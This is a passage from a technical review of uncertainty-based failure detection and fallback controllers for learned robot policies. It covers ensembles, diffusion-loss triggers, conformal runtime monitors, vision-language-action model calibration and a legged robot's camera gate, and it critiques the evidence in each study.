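Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, apply ensemble switching to a robot arm that handles vials and beakers. The arm lifts an object for inspection, moves one between two instruments, or inserts a vial into a rack. For each task, the team recorded 10 human demonstrations in simulation and used software to expand them into 4,000. They trained 15 recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier steps. Each network learned from a random quarter of the demonstrations. The robot carries out the average of the networks' actions, and the variance among those actions is the uncertainty score.

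To set the threshold for switching, Jones and colleagues ran the ensemble without a fallback and recorded the variance at every step for each of the seven components of an action. They fitted a smooth density to the values from successful runs and took its 90th, 95th or 99th percentile as the threshold. A component counts as uncertain if its variance exceeds the threshold in at least 8 of the last 9 or 10 steps. When more than two components are uncertain, a slower backup controller takes over and follows fixed rules for each phase of the task. At 50 decisions a second, the switch requires about a fifth of a second of sustained disagreement.

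The 90th-percentile threshold applies to single steps, so the share of successful runs that trigger the backup need not be a tenth. It depends on how much the high values cluster in time. The team chose the count of 8 using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct. The score reached 0.90 for lifting, 0.91 for moving and 0.87 for insertion. The least strict settings scored 0.67, the same as flagging every run would score if half the runs failed.

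The following success rates are averages over three sets of 100 simulated episodes:

| Task | One network | 15 networks, no fallback | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 75.7% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pick and place | 67.7% | 83.0% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| Insertion | 21.3% | 42.0% | 68.0% | 64.3% | 59.7% |

The fallback raised the success rate for every task and every ensemble size. Success rose most in pick and place with five networks, from 63.7% to 98.3% at the 95th percentile.

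These gains do not show that the variance identified the right moments to switch. The paper does not report success rates for the backup alone or for a robot that switches at random. If the backup alone succeeded in nearly every pick-and-place episode, switching often for any reason would help. The pick-and-place and insertion results fit this explanation, because with 15 networks, success was highest at the lowest threshold, which triggers the backup most readily. The single network also appears to have trained on only 1,000 demonstrations, so some of the ensemble's advantage over it may come from more data.

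The effect on safety was smaller. With one network, the robot dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees, which counted as a safety violation, in 3.3% of lifts, 11.3% of pick-and-place episodes and 62.3% of insertions. With 15 networks and a fallback threshold at the 99th percentile, the rates were 1.3%, 2.0% and 25.3%. Much of this improvement came from the ensemble. For lifting, the rate was already 2.3% with 15 networks and no fallback.

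For insertion, violations made up less than half of the ensemble's failures without the fallback. The 15-network ensemble failed in 58% of those episodes, so its violation rate was below 29%. With the fallback, the violation rate was between 22.7% and 27.7%, depending on the threshold. Most of the failures that switching prevented therefore seem to have been timeouts, in which the robot fails to finish, rather than dropped or toppled vials.

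Jones and colleagues present the system as protection against unfamiliar conditions, but they report no test of it under distribution shift. Start and goal positions came from the same 20-centimetre square throughout the work. They also hypothesise that disagreement between the networks grows in proportion to the error of their actions. As support, they show that variance was lower in successful runs than in failed ones. This is evidence that variance can rank runs, but they did not measure whether it tracked the error at each step or whether its size was calibrated.

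The team also ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm without retraining it, but reported no success rates or handover counts. The ensemble ran inside the simulator and sent joint positions to the real arm, so its inputs may have come largely from the simulation. If so, the physical demonstration hardly tested how the ensemble responds to real conditions.

### Failures that the trigger missed

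During the insertion tests, Jones and colleagues saw the learned policy reach unrecoverable states without triggering the backup. For example, a vial could sit slightly wrong in the rack while the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold. These failures occurred in simulation under familiar conditions, so they do not show that distribution shift caused the ensemble members to agree.

The ensemble may miss leaning vials because its 15 networks receive a vial's position but not its orientation. If a vial leans in the rack after the gripper releases it, the networks all receive almost the same input as for an upright vial, so their predictions should differ no more than they would for an upright one. Adding networks would not help. Jones and colleagues propose adding force sensors, which could supply the missing information.

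Correct detection can also come too late. Many insertions failed because the robot released the vial at an angle and it toppled out of the rack, which the backup could not undo. At other times, the switch came at a bad moment and the backup tipped the object over. In lifting with five networks, the violation rate was 1.7% (about 5 of 300 episodes) without the backup and 3.7% (about 11 of 300) with it at the 99th-percentile threshold, but this difference could be due to chance.

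### Good ranking on the wrong scale

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) measured ranking and calibration separately on the same robot data. Singh tested a published five-member ensemble that predicts how the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, will move. The ensemble serves as a simulator for training policies, which receive less reward for actions whose outcomes the members disagree about. The test data were ten 20-second recordings of one gait.

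For 100-step forecasts, ensemble disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90, so disagreement was a very good indicator of which predictions were worse. But only 4.6% of the true values lay within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. If the errors followed a single Gaussian distribution, the predicted standard deviation would be too small by a factor of about 17.

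Part of the cause is how the software makes long forecasts. After each step, it averages the five predictions and gives this average to every member as the next input, which keeps their predictions from drifting apart as errors accumulate. When Singh let each member continue from its own prediction, coverage rose to 33%. The members also share most of their layers, which limits how their predictions can differ.

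Each member also predicts a variance of its own, but this shrinks towards zero because of the training loss. The software draws a random prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ and penalises its squared distance from the true value $y$. The expected penalty is

$$(\mu - y)^2 + s^2,$$

which is always lowest at $s = 0$, however large the errors are. Osband and colleagues had described the same problem in 2018 for networks that estimate future reward.

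A fallback that starts when the uncertainty score exceeds a high percentile of past scores could still work with such an ensemble, but a rule that stops the robot when the predicted position is uncertain by more than 5 centimetres would trigger far too late. Rescaling the spread for each forecast length restored coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, and results were mixed on recordings left out of a model's training. Singh did not train a policy or test a fallback, and the recordings did not include a deliberate shift.

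Uncertainty estimates can also be too cautious. *DADEE* (2024) combined several uncertainty estimates with a safety filter that changes a simulated robot's actions when they might lead to a collision or another unsafe state. Without any uncertainty estimate, the error rate was 24.2%. At a required safety level of 90%, which allows a 10% error rate, the rate was 3.7% with dropout and 0.4% with an anchored ensemble, which pulls each network's weights towards a different random draw. Dropout's error rate hardly changed as the required level rose from 60% to 90%, so engineers could not use that level to choose how cautious the robot should be.

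Uncertainty estimates are sometimes poor because the method assumes the wrong error distribution. *Deep Network Uncertainty Maps for Indoor Navigation* (2018) reports that dropout modelled the uncertainty in a robot's distance to obstacles poorly, as did another method that assumed Gaussian errors. A distribution with heavier tails fitted considerably better.

### Limiting the rate of missed triggers

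Engineers can limit missed triggers directly if they have examples of the failures. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* does this for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. The network that estimates the aircraft's position was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In each of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft left the runway.

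This system's trigger is an autoencoder rather than an ensemble. The autoencoder is a second network that compresses each image and reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The researchers define a fault as a position error of more than 1.3 metres or a heading error of more than 7 degrees. They record the trigger's score at the first fault in each calibration run and choose a threshold that most of these scores exceed. The fallback controller brakes to a stop using only the wheel sensors.

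If $n$ calibration runs contained a fault, the probability of missing a new fault is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \text{TV},$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen risk and TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the conditions at the first fault have changed since calibration. With $\delta = 0.08$ and 49 faults, the limit is 10% if nothing has changed. If TV is 0.3, it rises to 40%. Engineers usually cannot measure TV for conditions they have not yet met.

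The researchers calibrated the trigger on 100 runs in mixed weather and tested it on 900 more with the same mix. The rate of missed faults stayed within every limit they set, and there were almost no false alarms even with the limit at 5%. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure.

As with other conformal thresholds, the limit would hold for any score, so only the low rate of false alarms shows that the reconstruction error ranked faults well. The position network never trained on rain or snow, but the trigger's calibration runs included both, so the test does not show how the trigger would respond to weather missing from those runs.

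The method also plans a fallback before it is needed. In another simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it could not land safely. The planner slowed the drone before the road until it had found a path that let it land on the far side if its vision failed. A drone with a simpler planner looked for a landing site only after its vision failed, and it came down on the road. Both drones had a perfect fault detector, so the difference came entirely from the planning.

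## Diffusion policies, robot foundation models and learned sensor-reliability signals

Some robot systems treat disagreement between networks about the next action as a sign that a fallback should take over. Such disagreement can be misleading when a task has several good solutions, because competent networks may choose different actions.

### Disagreement between competent networks

Suppose five networks steer a robot towards an obstacle that demonstrators passed on both sides. Three networks steer 30 degrees to the left and two steer 30 degrees to the right. All five plans are safe, but the standard deviation of the angles is about 29 degrees. In an unfamiliar room, the same networks output angles of −8, −4, 2, 7 and 10 degrees. None of them has learned what to do there, but the standard deviation is only about 7 degrees. A fallback that starts when the standard deviation exceeds 15 degrees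 would therefore start at the obstacle but not in the unfamiliar room.

The five angles at the obstacle average 6 degrees to the left, which could steer the robot into it. A robot that carries out the average action, as Jones and colleagues' laboratory arm does, might therefore need its fallback there, even though any one network's angle would have taken it past safely.

The problem is worse for generative policies, which can represent several distinct solutions. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of actions remains. Given the same image twice, it may pass an obstacle on the left once and on the right the next time. Disagreement within an ensemble of diffusion policies is therefore partly due to chance.

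### The diffusion loss as a trigger

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use a single diffusion policy's own training loss as the uncertainty score. In training, the algorithm adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a demonstrated action sequence $a$, and the network learns to undo the damage given the observation $o$. The loss is

$$L = \bigl\lVert f(\epsilon, a, t) - f_\theta\bigl(o,\ \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\ t\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

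where $t$ is the noise step, $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original action remains, $f_\theta$ is the network's output and $f$ is the target, for example the noise itself.

At run time, the policy generates an action sequence, and the system adds noise to it in 512 random ways and averages the loss. The robot signals an expert to take over if this average exceeds a high percentile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th, for one or two decisions in a row.

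At the obstacle, both left and right turns are common in the training data, so the network can restore either one and the loss stays low. In the unfamiliar room, the network has not learned to restore any action, so the loss will probably be higher. It could still be low if the network accurately restores a bad action that it generated itself.

Lee and colleagues compared this score with the variance of five diffusion policies on simulated tasks. They trained the policies to succeed about half the time and ran 100 episodes per task:

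| Task | Failures flagged, diffusion loss | Failures flagged, ensemble | Successes flagged, diffusion loss | Successes flagged, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 81% | 23% | 69% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83% | 100% | 8% | 89% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% | 29% | 48% | 10% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 22% | 18% | 73% |

In the two-expert pushing task, one expert turned the object clockwise and the other counter-clockwise. The ensemble missed 71% of failures there, although the obstacle example might suggest it would raise too many alarms. Lee and colleagues think the conflicting demonstrations made the ensemble insensitive to unfamiliar states. The way they set the threshold could cause this. If the threshold is a high percentile of the disagreement on training data, and that data includes many obstacles with two safe routes, the threshold could be near 29 degrees.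 The 7 degrees of disagreement in the unfamiliar room would then be far too low to trigger the fallback.

The ensemble also flagged 89% of successes with one expert, so having several solutions cannot be its only problem. All methods used the same percentile, and another choice might have suited the ensemble better. The plugging results also contain an error, because the ensemble's reported accuracy is 37% but the rates above allow only 22% to 27%. The episodes varied the starting positions but included no deliberate distribution shift.

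The diffusion loss also needs much less computation. On the pushing task, using one policy instead of five made each round of training and threshold setting 7.8 times faster and inference 3.8 times faster.

### Combining unfamiliar observations with scattered actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only when two separate scores are both high.

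The first score measures how unfamiliar the observation is. A network with fixed random weights converts the policy's image features into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce these numbers on features from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs. It should be small for familiar features and larger for new ones, where the second network has not learned to match the first.

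The second score measures how scattered the policy's actions are. The system samples many action sequences for the same observation, sorts the actions for each future step into bins and adds up the entropy over all steps. Unlike variance, entropy does not depend on how far apart the bins are. Suppose the policy samples ten steering angles and the bins are 2 degrees wide. If the policy is choosing between two clear routes, with five angles at −30 degrees and five at 30, the standard deviation is 30 degrees and the entropy is 0.69. If the angles are spread evenly from −9 to 9 degrees, with one in each bin, the standard deviation is 5.7 degrees and the entropy is 2.30. The choice between two routes is therefore less uncertain than the even spread by entropy, but more uncertain by variance.

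FIPER requires both scores to be high because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar image, and sampled actions can scatter briefly even in a successful run. It sums each score over a short window and sets the thresholds, mostly by conformal prediction, using only successful runs, with 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks with changed block sizes, chair positions and similar shifts. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone. The best of the four baselines differs from task to task:

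| Task | FIPER | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 66% | 67% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 73% | 75% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 85% | 67% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 96% | 92% |
| Average over all tasks | 78% | 69% |

FIPER had the highest average because it never did much worse than the best baseline and did far better on the rope task. The entropy score alone reached 74%. On average, FIPER's alarms came after 30% of the maximum episode length. For every method, the team chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The baselines did not include an ensemble.

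Requiring both scores to be high prevented many false alarms. FIPER flagged 91% of failures and 35% of successes, whereas a version that needed only one high score flagged practically every failure but also 95% of successes. FIPER's conformal guarantee limits false alarms, but it does not cover the threshold type used for these results. With a threshold type that the guarantee covers, FIPER flagged 72% of failures and 16% of successes. The 16% still exceeds the planned false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, probably because some successes occurred in changed conditions, where the guarantee does not apply.

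### Calibration of vision-language-action models

Römer and colleagues tested only policies trained for a single task. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, can learn many tasks. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text and then train it on robot demonstrations.

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied four VLA models that choose actions from a list of discrete tokens and give each token a probability. They used the average probability of the chosen tokens as the model's confidence and compared it with how often the robot completed its task. Training does not ensure that the two agree, because the probabilities are for the robot's next movement, not for whether it will complete the task.

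The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. Two of the four models tended to have lower expected calibration error (ECE), measured before the first movement, on the groups of tasks they completed more often. The other two showed no clear trend.

Calibration also changed during a task, improving sharply until about halfway through, then levelling off or getting worse again. Near the end, a robot may have knocked over the bottle it was supposed to move and still have high confidence in its next movement. A fixed confidence threshold could therefore miss a failure that has already happened. In one episode, confidence fell sharply before the robot reached the bottle, early enough for a person to take over.

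Zollo and Zemel also tested two corrections. The first averages the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still acts on the original wording. This lowered ECE by up to about 40% for one model, OpenVLA. The second rescales confidence separately for each action component, such as wrist rotation or gripper opening. ECE differed between components by up to a factor of two, and separate rescaling lowered the overall error by almost 20% in some cases. Most of these tests used conditions similar to the training data, so they do not show whether either correction works under distribution shift.

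### Changed scenes and instructions

Many newer vision-language-action (VLA) models generate continuous actions from random noise, much like diffusion policies, and so have no token probabilities. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measure uncertainty in such a model by slightly changing its weights. They run four altered copies alongside the original with the same starting noise, so any difference between their actions comes from the weights. Sharing the noise makes it less likely that one copy goes left and another right by chance. Sampling several actions from one model instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the noise.

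The method was tested on π0.5, a VLA model, in versions of LIBERO with moved objects, altered surroundings or objects of different colours and sizes. It had the highest average detection scores of the five methods tested, but its performance varied widely even within one kind of shift. When objects were moved in a set of tasks about spatial relations, it gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 96% of the time. When objects were moved in a set of tasks about handling different objects, the figure was 64%. Sampling several actions from the unchanged model gave 94% and 48% on the same two tests.

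These figures may also partly reflect run length. Lee and Har use the highest score in each run, and failed runs usually last longer, so they have more chances to produce a high score.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compared the disagreement between two VLA policies with a distance-based score from just one. The score compares the features $z$ of the current observation with the features $Z$ of the training demonstrations:

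$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z),$$

where $k$ measures similarity, $K_{ZZ}$ contains the similarities between demonstrations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The score is near 0 at a stored demonstration and near 1 far from all of them. This is the variance of a Gaussian process, as in SNGP, but here it is added to a finished policy without limiting its weights. Feature collapse can therefore still hide an unfamiliar input.

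Keller and colleagues changed the starting conditions of LIBERO tasks and measured how often a changed observation scored higher than an unchanged one from the same task:

| Change | Distance-based score | Two-policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly reworded | 100% | 95% |
| Instruction from another task | 100% | 97% |
| Light reduced to 40% | 84% | 77% |
| Main camera moved by 4 cm and 6 degrees | 89% | 79% |
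| Target object moved by 10 cm | 82% | 69% |
| Mild image noise | 59% | 59% |
| Average over all 17 changes | 86% | 80% |

The gap was wider when "do not" was added to the instruction while the robot was moving. The distance-based score detected this change 78% of the time, and the two-policy disagreement detected it 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Mild noise did not noticeably reduce the policy's success, while blacking out the wrist camera reduced it to zero. To test when a handover helps, Keller and colleagues trained a second policy on many of the changes and handed it the most uncertain cases. With strongly reworded instructions, the original policy succeeded 13% of the time and the second policy 58%. When something partly hid the target, the second policy's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original's. Moving the camera hurt both policies about equally.

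Within each task, the distance-based score was somewhat better than the disagreement score for choosing cases. On a scale from 0 for random choice to 1 for perfect hindsight, the distance-based score reached 0.46 and the disagreement score 0.40. On LIBERO's standard starting positions, they reached only 0.11 and 0.07, respectively. Both scores could be used to identify tasks the policy had hardly trained on, but counting the demonstrations for each task worked at least as well.

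*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) also treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting failure as separate problems. Its system gave a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one 95% of the time. Predicting which unfamiliar runs would fail was harder. After 60 actions, a failed run received a higher risk score than a successful one 85% of the time, or 79% if the system ignored how the run had progressed.

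These results concern ranking, but *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing calibration under shift. Its detector reads a VLA model's internal features and sets limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms. On unseen tasks, these limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods.

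### A gate that learns from corrupted camera images

PROOF, a controller by Wang and colleagues, has a gate that learns from labelled examples when a four-legged robot should stop using its depth camera.

Training has two stages, both in simulation. First, a teacher network learns to walk using an exact map of the terrain. On rough ground, slopes and stairs, the simulator hides this map in about 40% of episodes, so the teacher also learns to walk without it. A student network then learns to imitate the teacher using depth images. The simulator occasionally corrupts these images for 0.1 to 5 seconds by blanking the whole frame, adding strong noise or inserting large rectangles. During each corruption, the teacher demonstrates walking without the map, and the gate learns to output "closed".

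The researchers tested the robot with stronger versions of the same three corruptions. They also tested one version without the variance estimate and gate, and another whose teacher had never practised without the map. Each figure is the share of 100 simulated episodes in which the robot crossed the terrain:

| Terrain | PROOF | No variance estimate or gate | No vision-free training |
|---|---|---|---|
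| Rough flat ground | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Uphill | 99% | 79% | 0% |
| Downhill | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Stairs up | 95% | 73% | 0% |
| Stairs down | 100% | 91% | 0% |

Learning to walk without vision made the largest difference, raising success on upward stairs from 0% to 73%. The variance estimate and gate added another 22 points. The researchers removed both together, so the test does not show how much the variance estimate contributes. The gate's other inputs might be enough to recognise a corrupted image.

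Wang and colleagues then tested the gate on two patterns that were not in its training data, stripes and reflection-like ellipses. It still ranked corrupted moments below clean ones 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for familiar patterns. But with the threshold fixed at 0.5, it missed 24% of the corrupted moments, up from 3%. It might miss fewer in practice, because a closed gate reopens only when the score reaches 0.8.

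The ranking therefore carried over to the new patterns much better than the threshold did. A higher threshold would probably have caught more corrupted images with few extra false alarms, since only 0.3% of clean moments scored below 0.5. However, engineers cannot check this for a corruption they have not thought of. The stripes and ellipses also cover parts of the image with false depths, as the training rectangles did, so the test provides little evidence about a shift that leaves the image looking normal, such as tall grass that the camera records as solid ground. Wang and colleagues say that the variance is neither a calibrated measure of terrain error nor a probability of corruption.

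The real-robot tests covered six corruptions on flat ground and stairs at three speeds, including standing still, with five trials for each combination. The robot failed in 7 of the 180 trials, each time while moving on stairs. Five of these failures occurred with motion blur, under which the robot failed half of its moving trials on stairs. The blur mixes each depth image with earlier ones, so the blurred image may look like an ordinary staircase in slightly the wrong place, and the gate may stay open. The study does not report the gate's output in these trials, and it gives no real-robot results under corruption for the other two versions. Its real-robot comparison of several methods, on gaps and high platforms, used uncorrupted camera images. All the methods did well on the easier obstacles, and PROOF had the highest success rate on the widest gap.

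The fallback is also limited to terrain that the robot can cross without vision. The teacher was never trained to jump gaps or climb high platforms without the map, because both require the location of the edges. If the camera fails just before a gap, closing the gate removes the bad images but does not provide that location. The robot would need a different fallback, such as stopping, which the study does not test.
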